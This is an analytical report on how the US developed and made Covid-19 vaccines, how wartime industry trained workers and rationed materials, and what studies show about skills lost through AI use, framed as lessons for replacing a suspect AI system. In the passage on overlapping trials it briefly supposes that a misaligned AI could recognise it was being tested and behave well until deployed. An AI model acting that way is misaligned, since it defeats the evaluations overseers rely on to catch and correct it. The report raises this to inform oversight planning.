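The American government bought vaccines in 2020 much as it bought ventilators, paying for large quantities before anyone knew which products would be useful. The vaccines did far more good than the ventilators. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar et al., 2023) cites estimates that Covid-19 vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year, including 1.1 million in the United States.

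American regulators authorised two vaccines less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus. No earlier vaccine had reached Americans nearly as fast, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). But the science behind the vaccines was decades old. Also, one of the factories the government had set aside for such an emergency ruined more doses than it delivered.

### From the viral sequence to the first injections

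| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccine research begins |
| End of March | The first clinical trials have started |
| 15 May | The government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 22 July | The government orders 100 million doses from Pfizer |
| 11 August | It orders 100 million doses from Moderna |
| 11 December | Regulators authorise Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use |
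| 14 December | The first Americans outside the trials receive it |
| 18 December | Regulators authorise Moderna's vaccine |

The first vaccine was authorised eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and Operation Warp Speed began about four months into that period. By then companies had designed vaccines and were testing them on people. The programme contributed mainly to the large trials, manufacturing and distribution that followed.

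Operation Warp Speed contributed less to the first vaccine than people often assume. Pfizer, which worked with the German company BioNTech, paid for its own research and development. The government promised only to buy the doses if regulators authorised them. Moderna received almost $1.8 billion of federal money for clinical trials, and its vaccine was ready a week after Pfizer's.

Pfizer was a huge company that could afford to take the risk without development money, and it had the promise of a large sale. The July order was worth $1.95 billion, according to *Monoclonal antibodies for COVID-19 therapy and SARS-CoV-2 detection*. But Moderna had never sold a product, and would probably have moved much more slowly without the government's help.

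### Backing several vaccines at once

The programme supported six vaccines that used three technologies. All six train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use tiny particles of fat to deliver messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the protein. The Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines deliver similar instructions inside a cold virus altered so that it cannot reproduce. Novavax and Sanofi made the spike protein itself and added, or planned to add, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

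Only the protein technology had previously led to a licensed vaccine. Officials included the other two because companies could in theory adapt them to a new virus and expand production quickly. None of the three required growing the dangerous virus, which also saved time.

Supporting several vaccines meant that the government did not have to wait for one to fail before starting on the next. Suppose that each had a 30% chance of success and that their chances were independent. The chance that at least one of the six would work was then

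1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%.

If vaccines using the same technology always succeeded or failed together, there were only three independent chances, and the probability of at least one success drops to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The variety of technologies therefore mattered as well as the number of vaccines.

The drawback was that the government bought a lot of vaccine it could not use. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reports that it had contracts for 1.7 billion doses by October 2021. Of these, 500 million were for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines, which American regulators had still not authorised in January 2022. That group included both vaccines based on the proven technology. If officials had supported only those two, Americans would have waited at least another year for a vaccine.

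A government that had to replace an AI system could spread its risk in the same way, by working on several kinds of replacement at once.

### Overlapping the trials

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases. Phase 1 checks its basic safety, usually in fewer than 100 volunteers. Phase 2 tests doses and looks for common side effects in up to several hundred people, and phase 3 measures how well the vaccine works in a much larger group. Companies tend to finish one phase before starting the next, partly to avoid paying for a large trial of a vaccine that an earlier trial would have ruled out.

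In 2020 the trial phases overlapped. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so after collecting early safety results but before completing phase 1. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before moving to phase 3, but this time it took three weeks. At least half of the companies also began testing on people before they had finished certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. One company had more than ten earlier toxicology studies.

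Moving this fast mostly cost extra money, but it also left the companies knowing less about their products than they normally would. One did not take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might be using more vaccine per person than necessary. During a shortage, that could mean fewer people were vaccinated. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines after trial participants had been followed for a median of about two months, whereas an ordinary licence application includes at least six months of safety data. This was a reasonable compromise, because most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. Severe allergic reactions were so rare that even a large trial would probably miss them. They became apparent once vaccination began, at a rate of 11.1 per million doses for Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 for Moderna's.

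Hurried testing would be riskier for a replacement AI system than for a vaccine. Both vaccines were about 95% effective in their trials, and a vaccine doesn't change when its trial ends. A misaligned AI might recognise that engineers were testing it and behave well until they put it into service.

### Manufacturing before the trial results

The programme paid for large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still going on. Setting up a vaccine plant and bringing it to full production takes months, so a company that waits for good trial results before it starts will have a working vaccine but very few doses. By January 2021 five of the six companies were manufacturing on a commercial scale, although regulators had authorised only two of the vaccines.

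If a vaccine failed, the doses would be worthless. Suppose that early production costs C and the vaccine has a probability p of working. The expected waste is (1 − p)C, since the government would have needed the doses anyway if the vaccine worked. Let L be the number of lives that having them sooner would save. If preventing a death is worth about $10 million, as in the ventilator calculation, early production is worthwhile when

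p × L × $10 million > (1 − p)C.

If the chance of success is 50% and the cost is $1 billion, L needs to be only 100. The United States had recorded 449,020 Covid-19 deaths by 5 February 2021, roughly 1,200 a day over the previous year. Getting vaccines even a few days sooner could therefore justify a great deal of waste.

A private company would find the same gamble much less attractive, because it would bear the whole loss if the vaccine failed and receive only the sale price if it worked. The government therefore took on much of the risk. It had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020 and at least $29.8 billion by September 2021.

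A government that suspected a widely used AI system could likewise start paying for a replacement while experts were still arguing about the evidence. If the suspicion turned out to be wrong, the government would have wasted some money. It could start early only if someone already had a replacement that was nearly ready.

### Scarce supplies and military staff

Vaccine makers around the world wanted the same materials. Staff at one American plant waited four to twelve weeks for items that used to arrive within a week, including chemicals and the disposable bags that line production tanks. Factories that could put finished vaccine into sterile vials were also scarce.

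By December 2020 the government had used the Defense Production Act to give priority to 18 supply contracts. This got one company the fats, bags and filters it needed. But the Defense Department's handbook for the programme warned that the Act was "not a miracle solution". Suppliers complained that the priority orders made it harder to plan production efficiently, and using factories to fill vaccine vials left less capacity for other life-saving medicines.

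The department also provided people who knew how to organise large projects. Military officials worked inside vaccine factories, where they could report a missing part the same day. They delivered protective clothing to trial sites and brought in trailers when clinics ran out of room. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. When two plants could not find enough quality control staff, the department lent them 16 people. Its contracting specialists used flexible agreements that avoided many of the usual purchasing rules. Senior officials joined working meetings so they could approve contracts quickly, which officials said cut months from the normal process.

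These methods also had drawbacks. The flexible agreements made it harder for outsiders to see where the money went. The office that handled much of the contracting could spare only 10 to 12 people for the programme at first, and asked them to work longer hours. Two vaccine companies said they had to give the same information to several agencies and were unsure who was in charge, though this improved.

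The programme also had a master schedule of hundreds of tasks, but it wasn't very useful. When GAO examined it in June 2021, about 41% of the unfinished tasks were missing a link to a task they affected or depended on. According to the schedule, one company could have started its phase 3 trial 667 days late without delaying its vaccine. The programme seems to have relied instead on constant conversation. In the autumn of 2020, teams of officials met each company every day to find out what was holding it up. Those teams could work without a good schedule because their members understood vaccines, factories and government contracts.

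### The head start

Scientists were developing the necessary technology long before 2020. Researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993, but the body tended to respond to artificial mRNA with inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, found a way to make mRNA that didn't provoke a strong reaction, and they improved it further in 2008. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013.

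The mRNA also needed protection on its way into cells. The fat particles that protect it came from research that began in the 1960s, and a Canadian team did much of the later work with money from its government.

Other scientists had already worked out which shape of the coronavirus's spike protein a vaccine should present to the immune system. Proteins like the spike change shape when a virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it presents the earlier shape. Researchers learned this from a respiratory virus for which a vaccine had failed in 1966. They identified the earlier shape of that virus's protein in 2013 and that of a human coronavirus's spike in 2016. When the new coronavirus appeared, they described its spike within weeks.

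Lalani and colleagues tried to work out how much the American government had spent on this research. They searched grant records for the scientists behind the main inventions, and found $337 million of directly related spending between 1985 and 2019, in 2022 dollars:

| Source of funding | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | $148 million | Moderna's mRNA vaccine against Zika |
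| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $116 million | Laboratory research and early trials |
| Defense Department | $72 million | Vaccine development at CureVac and Moderna |

The government spent another $31.6 billion on the mRNA vaccines between January 2020 and March 2022, 92% of it on doses. The earlier research accounted for only about 1% of the total, but it took decades and could not have been done in a few months in 2020, however much the government spent.

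The head start cost more than the $337 million. The researchers found another $5.9 billion in indirectly connected grants, but did not read the grant summaries to check their relevance. They also left out spending by private investors and other governments. According to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, BioNTech and Moderna each spent about ten years on research without a product on the market. BioNTech raised $270 million in a single round in 2018 and lost about €180 million before tax in 2019.

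The other vaccines had head starts too. Janssen had used the same altered cold virus for an Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi already made a flu vaccine with its protein technology. All six companies said such experience helped with steps they would normally have to repeat for each new vaccine.

The vaccine companies could also rely on people who knew how to run trials. NIH had paid for earlier trials of related vaccines, and in 2020 it lent research staff to several of the companies and helped them find clinics and volunteers. Building that expertise from nothing would have taken far longer than the trials.

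The timing was lucky. If the pandemic had come in 2010, nobody would yet have tested an mRNA vaccine in people or known which shape of the spike protein to use. Companies might still have made a vaccine by older methods, but probably not within eleven months. For AI, the equivalent of this head start would be replacement systems that engineers had already built and tested. A society that trusted its existing AI would have little reason to pay for them.

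### Fewer doses than planned

The programme set out to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses were ready on time, but by 31 January companies had released only 63.7 million to the government, about a fifth of the target. They had made more, but could not release vaccines that regulators had not yet authorised. The makers of the two authorised vaccines had contracts for 200 million doses by the end of March, so they had two months left to produce the remaining two thirds.

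A shortage of skilled people also contributed to the slow start. As with the bombers and the ventilators, they were harder to find than machines. Plants struggled to hire people experienced in making vaccines, particularly managers who could answer technical questions and keep production up to standard. The government helped foreign technicians get visas to install and test machinery from abroad.

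Production did catch up, and by September 2021 the government had acquired over 673 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone in the country. That was about sixteen months after the programme began and twenty after the virus's sequence became public. During that time the country could keep its power stations, food supply and hospitals running, which it might not be able to do if it suddenly lost AI.

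### Emergent BioSolutions and the reserved factories

The government had tried to prepare for this shortage. During the flu pandemic of 2009, vaccines arrived after the virus had spread widely. In 2012 the health department therefore chose three sites to make medicines for emergencies, including one in Baltimore owned by Emergent BioSolutions. They were supposed to be able to produce at least 50 million doses of flu vaccine within four months of a pandemic. The government put about $400 million into building and equipping them.

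The government then gave the three sites very little work. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that before Covid-19 they received orders worth only $33 million, mostly for small experimental batches. Keeping one site ready would have cost between $30 million and $60 million a year. A government review in 2018 found that two of the sites were using none of their capacity and the third only 7%. BARDA, which ran the scheme, avoided declaring sites ready because it would then have had to pay to keep them that way. Private manufacturers were reluctant to use the space, partly because the government might make them leave in an emergency.

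The sites had the buildings and machines, which officials called capacity, but lacked capability, meaning trained workers and reliable quality control systems. Workers develop those skills by making products regularly, and these workers had hardly any to make.

In May 2020 the government gave Emergent BioSolutions a $628 million contract to reserve space for making Covid-19 vaccines. The company made ingredients for the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Inspectors had found in April that its staff lacked training for their tasks and that its precautions against contamination were inadequate. One executive told a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement", according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the congressional Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

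Emergent hired temporary workers, most with little or no experience of making medicines. In October and November it abandoned or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because of microbes. AstraZeneca sent its own experts, who blamed poor cleaning. Before an inspection in February 2021, Emergent employees removed labels that marked some containers as possibly faulty. A month later the company discovered that it had contaminated one vaccine with the other, and it stopped production from April to July.

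More batches failed after the plant resumed production. An August 2022 update, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions*, put the total loss at more than 525 million doses. Regulators released just over 180 million of the doses the plant made before the pause.

The investigators were Democrats examining a contract from a Republican administration, so they had a political interest in a harsh verdict. But they relied heavily on the company's own emails, and inspectors from the European Union, Canada and South Africa also found that the plant fell short of their standards. GAO similarly concluded that none of the reserved sites could reliably make vaccine for the whole country. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis puts the amount Emergent received at $330 million, while GAO lists $506 million. Keeping the plant ready for eight years would have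 cost $240 million to $480 million, which is less than GAO's figure.

Americans could still get vaccinated after Emergent's failure because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were made in other plants. Supporting several vaccines had protected the country against a factory failure as well as a failed vaccine. The case closely fits Shelby's warning about firms that document fallbacks without giving them the resources they need.

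### Vaccine capacity since 2021

Operation Warp Speed changed its name in April 2021 and closed that December, when the health department took over its work. Military officials had led three of its five main areas, and 76 of them were still working on it in September 2021. The health department had plenty of scientists but found that it lacked people with the right logistics skills. It hired a contractor in October to fill the gap, and was still waiting for some of the contractor's staff in December.

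GAO found no plan for filling the vacancies in four of the seven areas the department had assessed. The department replied that it had finished the handover and its staffing assessments on time. The loss of expertise was also gradual, since the Defense Department agreed to keep helping with contracts until at least September 2023. But in April 2022 BARDA had only half the contracting staff it needed.

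The government has also replaced the scheme that included Emergent with a partnership involving a wider group of companies, which officials hope will have enough ordinary business to keep their workers in practice. They want the partnership to produce enough vaccine for every American within 130 days of identifying a new threat, less than half the time it took just to authorise the first Covid-19 vaccine. In February 2023 the partnership still had no dedicated funding, and GAO could not tell how it would avoid the old problems.

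Then, in August 2025, the health department announced that it would wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, and start no new ones. That is more than the $337 million that Lalani and colleagues traced for the whole period before the pandemic. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and said that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. His objection was mainly about infection, but the strongest evidence for the vaccines is that they prevent deaths.

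The announcement did not cover NIH research grants, but these may also be at risk. *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* (Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues, March 2026) warned that growing scrutiny of the field could threaten decades of progress.

Despite the cuts, Pfizer and Moderna are probably better prepared to manufacture an mRNA vaccine than they were in 2019, because they have since made hundreds of millions of doses. But companies have little reason to develop vaccines for diseases that may never spread, and public money paid for much of the early work on such vaccines. If the next pandemic comes from a virus that nobody has studied, scientists may have to do some of that work after the pandemic begins.

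## Whether the skills would still be there

The car makers of 1942 and the ventilator and vaccine makers of 2020 all relied on people who already had relevant skills. A society that had left such work to AI for years might have too few people with those skills.

Optimists have a good reply to this, which is that most of the wartime workers were beginners.

### How wartime industry trained beginners

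Almost 2.1 million Americans were making aircraft and aircraft parts in December 1943, and at most one in twenty of them had worked in the industry four years earlier. Many had never worked in a factory. Employers could use them because engineers split skilled jobs into simple ones. A trained machinist chooses the tools, sets up the machine, cuts the metal and measures the result. If the firm divides the job, one machinist can set up a row of machines for a dozen newcomers, who each learn a single cut.

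Gunsights and periscopes needed precisely ground lenses, and the time it took to train a lens grinder fell from about five years, by the trade's estimate, to months. The change began in 1940, when the government's new Training Within Industry service studied what lens grinders did and found that the job was made up of separate tasks, many of them fairly easy. Experienced grinders kept the hardest tasks, and newcomers learned the others one at a time.

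The service then taught supervisors how to teach, mainly through a ten-hour course called Job Instruction. Supervisors learned to break a job into steps and write down the points that decided whether each step went right. They then showed a worker the job, had the worker do it while explaining it back, and checked on the worker less and less often. By its own count, the service had certified more than 1.6 million people at over 16,000 plants by 1945. Most of the plants in its final survey reported that output had risen by at least a quarter, but many were also getting new equipment, so not all of the increase came from the courses.

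This is strong evidence that beginners can become useful within weeks or months. But the courses depended on experienced people passing on what they knew. Someone who understood lens grinding had to decide which tasks a beginner could manage, and a supervisor who had never done a job could not have listed its important points.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much the number of experienced people matters. Suppose that an occupation has E people who can do the work and teach it, that it needs N, and that it can double its numbers every d months. The time it needs is

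T = d × log₂(N/E).

The aircraft industry doubled its workforce about every eleven months. If it had started with 10,000 people instead of 100,000, reaching the same size at that rate would have taken about three years longer. This estimate leaves out a lot, including the wait for new factories and the managers who came from other industries. Still, losing half its experts would set a country back by only one doubling, while losing all of them would leave it nobody to start from.

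Splitting jobs up also works best when the work is repetitive. A factory makes the same part thousands of times, but a doctor or a grid controller is most needed when something unusual happens. Hospitals ran into this limit in 2020, when they could not train ventilator operators nearly as fast as factories built ventilators.

### What people lose in minutes

Most experiments on AI and skill last less than an hour. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set, three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some of them with an AI assistant. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone.

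| Task | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in that group. The second experiment instead screened people with an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance.

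How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the controls. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores at the start were similar.

People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just done eleven or twelve problems on their own, so part of the gap reflects practice they gained rather than ability the others lost. Participants were also paid the same whatever they answered, so they lost no money by giving up. A clerk with patients waiting would probably try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day.

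In one experiment, programmers learned less about a new library when they could use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives it as 17%. On average, the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

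The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Four people who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches the one for fractions.

The researchers also had trouble stopping people from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite stricter warnings. An employer who set aside time for staff to practise without AI might have the same problem.

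In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute period in which some of them could buy hints from a simulated AI. People with cheap hints improved less than people with none, but the difference was statistically weak, and both groups were equally accurate at the end. How long people thought before asking for help predicted their improvement better than how many hints they bought. Performance with AI also overstated how well people later did alone. A manager who judged how well a hospital could run without AI by how well its staff worked with it would make the same overestimate.

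### What doctors lose in months

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. Doctors there used it for only some examinations.

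The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with those done in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, it weakened their skill within three months.

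There are several reasons to doubt that it did. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after, and the two groups differed. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, so its detection rate should have been higher, but unrecorded differences could have lowered it. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues add in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

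That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as in the main result. The study may have been too small to establish the drop. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so any growths the doctors missed were probably the less serious ones.

Doctors debated the result in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors using AI might be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this would be harmless as long as hospitals held regular sessions without AI to maintain doctors' unaided skills. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that clinical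 trials should now test whether the effect was real. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped.

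| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

The trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For the experienced group, the results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it. Some doctors disliked the AI's sound signal, and if they largely ignored the tool, it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

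Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone, which would strongly support the optimists' case. But the Polish result may also have been a fluke. If so, the Norwegian doctors had no lost skills to recover, and their results would be little evidence about recovery.

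Colonoscopy is a mild test of whether people lose skills when they use AI. The doctor still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and removes the growths, and so uses most of the skill every day. When an office hands a whole task to AI, its staff get no practice in it.

### What a firm lost in ten years

An accounting case from Finland comes closer to that situation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines an IT and financial services firm of almost 1,000 people. For more than a decade, the firm had used specialised software to track fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculate how much value they lost each year. In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that did not do this automatically.

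The accountants now had to make the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet, and found that they had forgotten much of how to do them. A later paper on the same case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), reports that reliance on the software had left the accountants, and therefore the firm, unable to carry out the process without it. In interviews roughly one to two years after the change, the accountants still resented the extra work and thought mistakes were likely.

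Nobody had noticed the problem while the software was running. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". The researchers describe a vicious circle. People who trust a system pay less attention to what it does, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check the results less carefully. As they understand less, they rely on the system more. Because the results still look right, neither staff nor managers have reason to worry.

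The evidence is thin in places. The study included 18 interviews, but only three people mentioned the old software in the first round, and only two of them worked on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the firm bought the software. The accountants might also have struggled with any unfamiliar system, although that would not explain why they had to relearn the calculations.

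Even so, the firm had advantages that a society losing its AI might lack. Its managers chose when to make the change, and its other systems kept working. The calculations were standard accounting, so the firm could have recovered the missing knowledge from textbooks and from other firms, which had not lost their software at the same time.

Other evidence on long periods of automation is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to fly by hand, but get worse at following what is happening, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. People would need these abilities most after losing an AI system. The programmers in the Trio experiment also fell furthest behind at finding errors. Habitual users of satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years than other people, though people who already have a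 poor sense of direction may use it more.

Calculators are the optimists' best counterexample to the idea that relying on a tool erodes skill. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that pupils who used them became better at arithmetic and problem-solving. But those pupils had teachers who could do the sums by hand, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a calculator takes over less of the thinking than AI can.

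### Experts who were never trained

The Finnish accountants had at least known how to do the work once. Never-skilling occurs when people do not learn a skill because AI has always done the job for them. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that people become competent by trying, failing and revising, so a learner whose tool does all three will not become competent, however good the finished work looks.

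This is a theoretical argument, but some experiments support it. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of the AI that guided students instead of giving them answers did less harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts learning an elite skill practise differently from older ones, in a way consistent with using AI, but it does not establish that AI is the cause.

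The Norwegian trial provides little evidence about this danger. Even its less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so none of them learned the procedure with AI from the first day. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need several hundred colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate. If AI took over the searching, a new doctor could do that many without learning to search.

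It would be harder to make up for a generation that was never trained than for experts who are out of practice. People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and a retired controller or an accountant who has moved to another department can often come back. Someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning and needs a teacher. Experts are also the teachers, so an occupation that stops training beginners loses both the people who do the work and the people who could train replacements.

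The loss would be slow at first. If careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, an occupation that takes in no beginners loses a quarter of its members in ten years and half in twenty. After 35 years only an eighth are left, and the occupation has to double three times to return to its old size. At the rate the wartime aircraft industry grew, that would take less than three years. If the skill takes so long to teach that numbers double only every five years, it would take fifteen years.

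These dates support the optimists' case if dangerous AI arrives soon. Most of today's doctors, accountants and engineers learned their jobs without AI and will still be of working age in 2035. The loss of skills could still begin early, because the slow hiring that Lichtenberg describes means few beginners are getting started. Work quality would hardly suffer until older staff began to leave.

AI could also slow the loss of skills. The people who asked for hints with their fractions did about as well as those who had no AI, and a good AI tutor might train beginners faster than a busy supervisor. If a government had to withdraw most AI systems, an older model that it still trusted might do some of the teaching. But a firm that can get the work done without trainees has little reason to pay for their training.

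### How fast a skill comes back

No study has measured how long a whole occupation takes to regain a skill it has lost. The short experiments ended before anyone could recover, the Norwegian trial found no loss, and the Finnish case covers only one process in one firm. Wartime training shows how quickly people learned new jobs, but those jobs had been simplified and were taught by people who already understood them.

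Few AI researchers are working on deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences, which published about 18,000 papers in 2025, and found none on the subject. Their keyword search would have missed work that uses other terms, and much of the relevant research appears in medical or management journals. But researchers in those fields have focused more on whether people lose skills than on how quickly they regain them.

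Hospitals and banks could fairly cheaply collect the missing figures on how quickly staff could learn to do the work without AI. A hospital might turn off its AI scheduling for a few weeks each year, keeping the system on standby, and record how long staff took to schedule by hand to an acceptable standard. It would need to include people hired since it adopted the AI, because testing only veterans would measure how well they remembered the job, not whether anyone could take over from them.

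## Whether the systems that organise a response would still work

A hospital whose staff could schedule operations by hand would still need an oxygen supplier, a haulier to deliver the oxygen and a bank to pay them both. If oxygen ran short, somebody would also have to decide which hospitals got it. The American government struggled with such decisions early in the Second World War, when it had plenty of factories but could not settle whose orders came first. Germany had much worse trouble later, because it lost the railways its officials needed to carry out their decisions.

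### The War Production Board and the failure of priority ratings

Between August 1939 and August 1941, President Roosevelt set up four agencies in turn to organise war industry, and resisted putting one person in charge. In January 1942 he created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a purchasing executive from the retailer Sears. Nelson soon agreed that the army and navy could place orders without the Board's approval. He may have had little choice, because the Board had no staff who could evaluate so many contracts.

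Officials ranked contracts by giving each one a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10. A manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how this system broke down. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials gave many contracts that rating. Contractors could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they did the same. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ratings above those. A top rating became merely a "hunting license", which let a manufacturer look for materials but did not guarantee them.

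The ratings were flawed because they gave a firm a place in the queue but did not guarantee it any particular quantity. Suppose a steel mill can make 100 tons this month and has A-1 orders for 150. Under the ratings, the mill must put off its A-2 orders, but it has no rule for choosing which 50 tons of A-1 orders to put off as well. Priority worked better for ventilators and vaccines in 2020, probably because so few contracts had it.

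In 1942 the Board tried telling each manufacturer what it could buy, based on detailed reports of the firm's contracts and stocks. The scheme covered a long list of materials, and the Board had too few people to run it. Officials couldn't learn much from the mills' order books either. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* mentions an order for raw material that investigators traced to the sixty-fourth subcontract in its chain, by which point nobody at the mill could tell which weapon the metal was for.

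### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In November 1942 the Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which the investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt had devised. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. "Claimant agencies" told the Board how much of each metal they needed. There were seven at first and fourteen by August 1943, including the War Department and the Office of Rubber Director, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). The Board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount. Each agency had to cut its programmes to fit.

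Suppose that the mills can make 1,000 tons of steel in a quarter and the agencies ask for 1,300. The Board allots 1,000 tons, of which the War Department gets 400. The department gives 100 tons to a tank maker that had hoped for 130. Each tank takes 10 tons, including the steel in its parts, so the firm now plans to build ten tanks instead of thirteen. It keeps some of its allotment and passes the rest to the supplier of its transmissions, which in turn passes some to a gear maker:

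| Firm | Tons received | Tons passed on | Tons ordered from mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank maker | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Transmission maker | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Gear maker | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The three firms together order exactly 100 tons. Each order carries an allotment number, which works as a ration ticket and identifies the programme and the period. The mill fills the order and reports the shipment to the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

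The Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* calls the tank maker a prime consumer and its suppliers secondary consumers. It classes certain listed goods as Class B products. The makers of these goods often sold to a wide range of customers and could not easily have collected a share of steel from each one, so they got their metal directly from the Board.

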